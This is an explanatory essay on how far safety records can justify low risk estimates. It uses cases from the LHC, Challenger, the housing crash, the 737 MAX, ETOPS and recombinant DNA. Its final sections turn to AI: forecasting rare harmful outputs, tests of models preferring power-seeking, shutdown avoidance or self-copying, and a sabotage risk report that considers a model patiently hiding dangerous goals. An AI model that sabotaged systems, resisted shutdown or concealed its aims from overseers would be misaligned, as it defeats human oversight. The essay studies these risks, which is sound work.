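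1. **Tiny black holes decay.** Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that they evaporate almost at once. Separately, quantum mechanics implies that an object made by colliding ordinary particles can turn back into ordinary particles.
2. **If they do not decay, most should keep an electric charge.** Charged objects slow down in matter, so the Earth and the Sun would have trapped those made by cosmic rays, and both are still here. To escape this argument, black holes would have to lose their charge without decaying, although both processes depend on similar quantum principles.
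3. **If they are both stable and neutral, they are still harmless.** Either they would grow too slowly to matter, or they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

The third argument takes up most of the paper. If there are extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and returns to normal at some longer distance. If that longer distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole consumed the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes in white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with roughly the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star. Yet some white dwarfs have survived for more than a billion years. The two ranges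 overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies wherever gravity returns to normal.

Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions, supposing that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. If space has three extra dimensions, for example, a black hole would need at least 6 billion years to grow large inside the Earth but no more than about 80 million years to consume a white dwarf.

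### Why the collider case is a good dismissal

If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A single argument would have to be extraordinarily reliable to match that. Here the failures are only partly independent, because a mistake about quantum mechanics could undermine the arguments about decay and charge together. The white dwarf argument reduces the remaining doubt most because it depends on the ages of stars and on how matter falls into a black hole, not on whether black holes evaporate.

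People can also share a bias. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's safety review, including Mangano, worked at CERN. Johnson quotes another of them, John Ellis, as calling the outcome of such reviews a "foregone conclusion." Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real, with each criticising the other's work.

Ord and colleagues praised the LHC's safety case for its thoroughness but did not think it should be the final word. They calculated that even if society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths and the case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

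There is a fairly good argument that the LHC would probably be safe even if the white dwarf calculation were wrong. An error in that calculation would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from evaporating. Giddings and Mangano list what else would have to be true for the LHC to be dangerous, and most physicists consider the first condition (extra dimensions of the right kind) unlikely and the second (black holes that do not decay) close to impossible. This makes the LHC the best example of a very small risk that people could reasonably dismiss, and the case for dismissing it did not depend on the safety record of earlier colliders.

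The LHC's safe operation since then adds little to the evidence. Eighteen years without a disaster only put an upper bound of about 15% on the annual risk, which is far weaker than the evidence from cosmic rays. A slow disaster might also not be visible yet. In one scenario, which the evidence from white dwarfs rules out, a black hole might take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

The colliders' measurements have been more useful. Ellis and colleagues report that the particles from RHIC's collisions matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would produce. Because strangelets would melt at far lower temperatures, Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making one to that of "producing an icecube in a furnace." The LHC would be at least as hot. RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are similar to the iron in cosmic rays and on the Moon, and the results supported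 assumptions behind the argument from the Moon's survival.

A more powerful machine still needs its own safety case. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) considered a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They recalculated how many black holes it might make, how many the Earth would trap, and what we could learn about them from observing stars, rather than relying on the LHC's record of safe operation.

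### Would the bomb ignite the air?

Physicists had faced a similar question while developing the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Edward Teller did calculations suggesting that the bomb's heat might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the case against this in 1946, a year after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces their main finding that, at any temperature, the heated air would lose energy to radiation faster than nuclear reactions could replace it.

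This safety case had less support than the LHC's. It was mainly a single argument about energy, and there were no natural nuclear explosions in air to check it against. But the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked data and still found that the reaction would die out. Such a margin protects against model errors like the one at Castle Bravo, where the yield was two to four times the prediction. They also acknowledged that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called for further work. In 1979, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeated the analysis and found that no nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Even if the sea had 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen), igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

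The best-known number from this episode appears not to have been calculated. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large." A precise-looking probability can therefore be less reliable than the physical argument it is meant to summarise.

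### Does the method forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that their method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. In their view, there is no known way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways that turning it on could be disastrous, but no comparable way that leaving it off could be.

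The method doesn't rule out very small probabilities either. A lottery organiser can safely say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, because the calculation is simple and many draws have tested it.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example becomes 90% of one in a billion plus 10% of one in a million. That is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

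It is harder to say where P(X|not A) should come from. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what value to use. Yet it can determine the whole answer, as their example shows if we keep the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw and change only this number:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One in 10 | About one in 10,000 |
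| One in 1,000 | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About two in a billion |

The best way to choose the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is to ask what we would believe if we had never heard the argument. That requires a prior, and so we again face the difficulty of choosing a reference class. Neither critics of a safety case who assume that the number is large nor defenders who assume that it is tiny can do so without justification. The formula shows how much the result depends on this number, but it can't be used to determine the number.

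### One in a billion, or 99%

Some estimates for AI are extremely low, such as the one in 100 billion from the survey that titotal described. Suppose someone argues more modestly that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is one in a billion, because AI will always depend on people to run its power stations and chip factories. We might be 90% confident in this argument, which is generous for a claim about technology that nobody has built yet. If it is wrong, we could fall back on the median sceptic's 0.12% from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The overall risk is then

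0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.00012,

or about one in 8,300. This is 120,000 times the original claim, even though the fallback figure came from sceptics.

To keep the added risk below one in a billion with the same fallback, the chance of a flaw would have to be less than one in a million. No argument about how future AI will behave deserves that much confidence, given how often experts have misjudged even its rate of progress. Several independent arguments would help, as they did for the LHC. But a system that concealed its abilities and aims could defeat a sceptic's original argument along with any added arguments that AI will have no motive to harm people and that people could shut it down in time. Advanced AI also has no equivalent of the white dwarfs, which provided billions of years of natural experiments.

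This calculation shows only that an argument can't justify a one-in-a-billion estimate unless the argument is almost certain to be right. It doesn't show that the risk is one in 8,300. Nearly all of that figure comes from multiplying the 10% by the 0.12%, and someone with good reasons for lower numbers would get a lower answer.

The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues in five steps that advanced AI is 99% certain to kill everyone. If each step has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 59% chance of being sound. If we would otherwise put the risk at 5%, the overall estimate becomes

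0.59 × 0.99 + 0.41 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60.

That is still alarming, but it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 40%. With less confidence in each step, or a lower fallback, the estimated chance of catastrophe would fall further.

Moderate estimates change much less. If an argument implies a 10% risk and has an 80% chance of being sound, and we would put the risk at 5% if it were unsound, the adjusted estimate is 9%. The formula is meant for the probability that a particular argument implies, so before applying it to someone's probability of doom or safety, we need to check whether they have already allowed for their argument being wrong. If they have, adjusting the number again would count the same doubt twice.

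## Past cases where the argument failed and where it held

The case that the Large Hadron Collider was safe rested on well-tested physics and billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Most people who make a rare-failure argument have much less evidence, usually a short record and a belief about why it will continue. For the space shuttle, American house prices and the Boeing 737 MAX, that belief was wrong. Airlines that wanted to fly two-engine jets across oceans, and biologists who wanted to splice genes, also started with short records, but they extended them safely.

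### Challenger

NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

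Twenty-four flights without a loss were too few to support the managers' figure, because the risk could still have been as high as 12% per flight. Supporting that figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The record could hardly even show whether the managers or the engineers were right, since 24 safe flights in a row had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were.

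Earlier solid-fuel rockets were a better reference class, since the shuttle's two boosters were of that type. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24, though this includes early flights of new designs. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, that great care might get this below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

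The clearest warning came from the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. The seals were not designed to erode, but on several flights gas had eroded them or blown past them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, says managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally "treated it as an acceptable flight risk."

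On one flight, the gas had eroded the ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed. If a bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

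Challenger also launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, at about 31°F (-1°C) compared with a previous low of about 53°F (12°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold and seals less well. Damage on earlier flights suggests that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. So the 24 earlier flights had not tested the shuttle in the conditions of this launch.

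The engineers knew this was a danger. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts how Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the boosters' manufacturer, Thiokol, had warned six months earlier that the seals could cause loss of life. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

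Feynman compared continuing to fly the shuttle to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little reassurance about the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision to launch Challenger, rejects that comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that nobody thought they were gambling, because engineers had analysed the damage and later flights seemed to confirm that flying with it was safe.

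Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings were hard to read at the time. A flight with damage often came before one with less damage or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some incidents seemed too odd to happen again, while others happened so often that they came to look like normal operation. NASA did stop flying to fix problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan uses the term *normalization of deviance* for the gradual acceptance of departures from the design. It happened again with insulating foam from the fuel tank, which had struck shuttles for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

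NASA's *Space Shuttle* gives the final number of missions as 135. Two of them, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the crew. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per mission, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been 39%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

NASA later used what it had learned to estimate the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports an estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. If the risk had stayed at that level, NASA would have had only about a 12% chance of 24 safe flights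 in a row. These estimates may be too high, because NASA made them knowing about the two accidents.

### Near misses that look like successes

Anyone who counts only losses will record a near miss as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people make this mistake in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had hurried an unmanned spacecraft to launch without investigating a possible fault. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome varied. In one the mission went well, in another the fault ruined it, and in the third the fault appeared but did no harm because the spacecraft happened to be at a safe angle to the sun.

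In one experiment, participants rated a manager whose mission avoided failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission succeeded, and both well above one whose mission failed. In a second experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone knew the odds that a storm would wreck it. The earlier storms had not changed those odds but had made them feel less threatening.

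In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people's reaction to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who heard only that their home had escaped damage took fewer precautions, while those who also heard how close the damage had come took more. All these choices were hypothetical, so the experiments can't show how large the effect was at NASA, where engineers studied the damage in detail.

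A near miss can greatly change an estimate of risk. Suppose the seal in a sound shuttle joint erodes on 1% of flights and never fails. In a flawed joint, the seal erodes on 30% of flights, and one in ten of those flights ends in disaster. If someone starts with a 10% belief that the joint is flawed, and a shuttle then returns safely with an eroded seal, that belief should rise to 75%.

- If they record only that the shuttle came back, the likelihood ratio is 0.97, and their belief that the joint is flawed falls to 9.7%.
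- If they also take the erosion into account, the likelihood ratio is 0.27/0.01, or 27, and their belief rises to 75%.

The same flight is therefore either very weak evidence of safety or strong evidence of danger, depending on how much detail about it is recorded.

### House prices

In July 2005, Ben Bernanke, then President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, stated the first step of the rare-failure argument almost word for word. When a CNBC interviewer asked him about the worst that could happen if house prices fell across the United States, he called such a fall "a pretty unlikely possibility" and said the country had "never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis."

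The record of national house prices was shorter than implied by the word "never". The federal government's index began only in 1975, so it covered about 30 years. Even if those years were independent, the upper bound on the chance of a national fall would be nearly 10% a year, or about 40% over five years, and they were not independent, because house prices tend to rise or fall for several years at a time. The economist Robert Shiller had also reconstructed older prices and found that they fell by about 30% around the time of the Great Depression. Some regions had seen large falls too, including one of more than a fifth in Los Angeles in the early 1990s.

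Meanwhile, banks and mortgage companies had greatly increased their lending to people with poor credit, often with small deposits and little proof of income. Many of these loans had a low interest rate that jumped after two or three years, so the borrower would need to refinance. While house prices were rising, anyone who fell behind could sell the house or borrow more against it, so few defaulted. Lenders took the low default rate as evidence that the new loans were safe, but it depended on prices continuing to rise. The loans were also helping to push prices up.

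*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reproduces forecasts that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers made in August 2005 for a typical pool of subprime mortgages. In their main scenario, investors would lose 5.6% of the pool. In a "meltdown," which they gave a 5% chance, house prices would fall 5% a year for three years and investors would lose 17.1%. The analysts knew roughly how much damage falling prices would do, but thought a fall very unlikely.

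House prices then fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012. The worst estimates were for securities that bundled pieces of many mortgage pools. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated securities of this kind a 0.12% chance of default within five years, but about 28% defaulted. The agency had modeled defaults in different places as largely separate events, even though a national fall in prices could cause them all at once.

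### The 737 MAX after its first crash

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century, and Boeing wanted pilots and regulators to treat it as one. According to the final report of the House Transportation Committee, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines nearly $400 million if the FAA had required simulator training for the new model. But the MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, and a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give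 it much more control over the aircraft, and that month the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The safety record of older 737s therefore didn't cover the software that caused the crashes.

After the first crash, the FAA calculated the risk, as critics of the rare-failure argument ask. In December 2018, it estimated that without a change to MCAS, the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, having already reminded pilots how to respond and expecting Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

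The decision is easier to understand over those seven months than over the full 30 years. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, so it implied about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. At that rate, about 350 aircraft flying for seven months had a 2% chance of another crash. Someone could accept that risk, though it was far above normal for an airliner.

The estimate rested on a weak assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS went wrong. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and described the result as "catastrophic." The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. If one pilot in ten would have failed, the chance of another crash before the fix would have been about 20% rather than 2%.

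The first crash was a sign that the estimate was too low. In less than a year and a half, the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft and flown for very roughly 170 aircraft-years. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of any crash in that time was less than 2%. The reminder to pilots might have made the aircraft safer after the crash, but a large gap between an estimate and what happened is a reason to doubt the estimate. Instead, FAA officials told members of Congress in February 2019 that the crash was a "one-off." By the time of the second crash, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft.

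### Twin-engine jets over oceans

Airlines have also used good records to justify greater risks, and in one case this worked well. US rules long kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, airlines asked to fly farther from airports. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit rose in stages to 75 minutes for some Caribbean flights in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000, the FAA allowed 207 minutes for some flights over the North Pacific.

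Each stage depended on how often engines shut down in flight. Before approving a combination of aircraft and engine, the FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience. The shutdown rate had to be about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute limit, and 0.02 or lower for the 180-minute limit. An airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying it 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that distance before going to 180.

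The usual fear was that one engine would fail, and then the other before the aircraft could land. Suppose a ten-hour flight is always three hours from an airport, and the shutdown rate is 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000. The two engines run for 20 engine-hours between them, so the chance that one fails is 20/50,000. The chance that the other then fails within three hours is 3/50,000. Multiplying these gives a chance of about one in 42 million that both fail. The same calculation for the earlier two-hour limit, with a shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, gives one in ten million, so flights under the later three-hour limit would have been safer.

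Nobody could have shown this by counting crashes, because the rule of three would require about 125 million flights without a double failure. But single shutdowns were common enough to count. An engine that just met the standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five in 250,000 hours. Airlines and regulators could investigate each one, remove its cause and see whether the rate fell. By 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought possible. Flights under the scheme grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

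The multiplication works only if the two engines fail independently. A mechanic could stop both by fitting the same part wrongly on each, so the rules restricted doing the same maintenance on both engines. Running out of fuel also stops both. A two-engine airliner landed without power in 1983 after its crew took off with too little fuel, and another did in 2001 after a fuel leak. Nobody died in either case. The FAA wrote that "we were extremely lucky" and used the two landings to justify requiring a low-fuel alarm. It took the safe landings as evidence that the margin of safety was too small, although NASA had concluded from eroded seals that it had a margin.

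The FAA also had to answer a rare-failure argument. Companies that made or flew aircraft with three or four engines said 35 years of safe long-distance flying showed that they did not need the new rules. The FAA replied that conditions had changed. More flights were crossing the poles and other remote regions, and the US military had abandoned airports on Pacific islands where an aircraft in trouble could once have landed. But the FAA accepted part of the argument and dropped the proposed maintenance rules for these aircraft, because their record on engine failure was good and they had more engines than they needed to stay in the air.

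### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. No accidents had been recorded because the work had hardly begun. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of the experiments, including those that put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Most of the work used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the group feared that an altered strain might escape and spread.

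About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions to match the suspected danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines based on this agreement in 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments and required the riskiest permitted ones to use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

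In the late 1970s, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH then tested directly whether the feared disaster could happen. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into laboratory *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Almost none of the mice became infected, although tiny doses of the virus itself infected mice easily. Other researchers found that the laboratory strain had lost the ability to settle in the human gut, and specialists in infectious disease concluded that it was extremely hard to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

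The NIH began relaxing its guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments in 1979, and by the early 1980s most of these experiments needed no special approval. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Paul Berg wrote that scientists had since carried out countless such experiments, and that none was known to have harmed public health.

Some scientists thought the precautions were unnecessary from the start. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it. Others thought the NIH was moving too fast. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life. The experiments might have been just as safe without any rules, so the outcome doesn't prove the rules prevented a disaster. The researchers did gain a good reason to stop worrying about this kind of work. That reason does not extend to experiments that make a dangerous virus more infectious, which neither the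 weakened bacteria nor the mouse tests covered.

### What separates the failures from the successes

| Case | What people counted | What had changed | How they responded to warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Flights without a loss | Much colder weather | Accepted the damage as normal |
| House prices | Years without a national fall | Looser lending | Gave a fall a low probability |
| 737 MAX | One crash, judged a "one-off" | New software in an old design | Kept flying while waiting for a fix |
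| Twin-engine jets | Engine shutdowns | Distance from an airport, in stages | Removed the causes and added alarms |
| Recombinant DNA | Infections in deliberate tests | Kinds of experiment, in stages | Paused, then tested the fear |

Neither the length of the track record nor self-interest distinguishes the cases where the argument failed from those where it held. The argument failed for house prices, which had the longest record, and held for recombinant DNA, which had almost none. It also failed for NASA and held for airlines, though airlines had as much to gain from longer flights as NASA had from keeping to its schedule.

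The successful cases differed from the failures partly in what people measured. In the successful cases, they measured something that had a known connection to the disaster and happened often enough to learn from, such as engine shutdowns or infections in mice. In the failures, people mainly counted the disaster itself, which was too rare for them to learn much from. NASA did have a suitable measure in the eroded seals, but took the erosion as a sign of safety.

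In the successful cases, each step also went only a little beyond the record and could be reversed. The FAA kept monitoring each aircraft's shutdown rate after approving it, and could withdraw its approval. By contrast, Challenger launched at a temperature more than 20°F below any in the record, and lenders made millions of the new loans before they could see how the loans performed when prices fell.

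Finally, it mattered who had the burden of proof. Airlines had to show that their engines were reliable before they could fly further, and the 1976 guidelines put a similar burden on biologists. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers instead had to show that flying was unsafe, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade managers. A short record can seldom prove that something is safe or unsafe, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

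### How often the argument fails

These cases don't show that rare-failure arguments usually fail, because people investigate disasters for years but soon forget warnings that came to nothing. Suppose engineers raise serious warnings about 1,000 projects with clean records, managers ignore all the warnings, and 20 of the projects end in disaster. Investigators will find an ignored warning in all 20 cases. Someone who reads only these reports might conclude that ignoring a warning usually ends badly, when it did so 2% of the time.

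Price uses Challenger to argue that the journal *Nature* was reckless to dismiss warnings about AI in 2023. The example shows that managers can be wrong when they are confident a risk is low, but not that the people warning about AI are right. Price notes some differences between the two cases. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas the AI that people fear most did not exist yet. The engineers also had institutions with a duty to hear them out, though those institutions did so badly.

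A fairer test is to take every system of a given kind and compare early estimates of its risk with what happened. Benjamin and colleagues collected such evidence to estimate how much to add for dangers that nobody has recognised yet. A major American study in the 1970s predicted one nuclear core meltdown in every 20,000 reactor-years. The world has had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. In early rocket launches, the total failure rate was about three times the rate from known causes for the American Atlas, and ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family.

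The American Delta rocket had almost no such gap. Its designers started with an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. A new system can therefore inherit a good record if it differs little from its predecessor and its designers have already learned from many failures.

These comparisons suggest that early estimates for complicated new machines are often too low by a factor of three to ten. That is a serious error, but much smaller than that of NASA's managers, whose figure was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. This range may also overstate the usual error, because Benjamin and colleagues could make such comparisons only for technologies that had failed often enough to study.

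## Judging the record of current AI systems

In 2026, AI began to build up a record of failures that people could study, as there already was for reactors and rockets. Early that year, one company published a rare-failure argument about its own models. It revised its conclusion in August after several failures became known, so we can check the argument against what people knew at each stage. But much of the evidence about AI comes from tests, and it is not obvious how to use test results to judge what will happen in real use.

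### From a thousand tests to a billion uses

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. By the rule of three, a test of that size that finds no harmful answers is compatible with anywhere from none to millions after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) narrowed that range in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

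A language model's output is partly random, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The chance that a query produces the harmful answer is called its *elicitation probability*. Researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to occur, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Two queries that both led to refusals may have very different chances of failure, such as one in 1,000 and one in a trillion.

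Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches, which is roughly what to expect from the riskiest of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that when *n* is large,

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* depend on the model and the kind of query. They estimate both constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, and then calculate *Q* for a much larger number of queries.

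In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 queries and extrapolates the pattern to larger numbers of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm by a third.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | One in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | One in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About one in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About one in 60 |
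| 1 million (forecast) | About one in 15 |

If the developer had taken one answer from each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. But a million such queries, answered once each, would have about a 73% chance of producing at least one.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Some misses were large. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. The simpler method also underestimated the risk more often, 72% of the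 time rather than 34%.

They then tested whether the method could forecast misaligned actions, meaning those the developer did not intend. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They estimated how often the model would prefer the misaligned answer in a larger sample, using only small samples in which it never had. Their estimates were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

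An error of a factor of 11 is small enough for a developer to tell whether to expect one failure or 1,000. But the experiments extended the pattern over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to hold over longer distances, but checking this would be too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users give a more capable model new kinds of work. The method is therefore useful for estimating how often a known kind of failure will happen under familiar conditions, but it can't forecast a failure that depends on conditions missing from the test.

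### Finding out what a rare failure looks like

A forecast of how often a model will fail doesn't show what the model will do when it fails. To learn that, developers need examples, and waiting for them is slow. If a failure happens once in 100,000 responses, collecting 500 examples takes about 50 million responses. Developers would rather provoke the failure, for instance by instructing the model to misbehave, but provoked failures may differ from natural ones.

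In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how much natural examples of a behaviour differ from provoked ones. To collect natural examples, they generated a billion responses from a small model and searched them for simple features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, that stood in for unwanted behaviour. Across 21 tasks, the features' frequency ranged from about one in ten responses to one in 100,000.

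None of the methods Xun and colleagues tried both used little compute and closely matched the natural examples. Instructing the model took little compute, but the results stopped getting closer to the natural ones after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on natural examples worked better after about a million runs, but most of those runs were needed to find the examples, which is the work developers want to avoid. Xun and colleagues deliberately chose an easy setting, and they expect methods that do badly in it to struggle with harder cases. A developer who has provoked and fixed a failure can't yet be sure that it was the one users would have encountered.

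### A rare-failure argument from February

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of whether its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe. One danger it considers is sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated this risk very low but "not fully negligible." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave nearly the same rating for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

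The rating rested partly on the record of earlier models:

1. People had used those models widely, including for important work.
2. If any of the models had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody had seen any.
4. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so it probably had no such goals either.

This argument is more careful than most of its kind because Anthropic also stated when it would not hold. It applies only if the new model was trained similarly to the old one, the old one is not much less capable, and people have looked hard for warning signs. Anthropic warned that the argument cannot be used to show that all future models will be safe. The company also had other evidence, including tests of the model's behaviour and signs that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to hide dangerous goals or carry out long, complex plans.

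The second step is the weakest, because a model that wanted to avoid getting caught might do nothing suspicious for months, and its record would look the same as a harmless model's. Anthropic admitted this but thought it very unlikely that models would become so patient without some earlier ones trying and failing. This is the argument that smaller failures would come first, and it depends on somebody noticing them.

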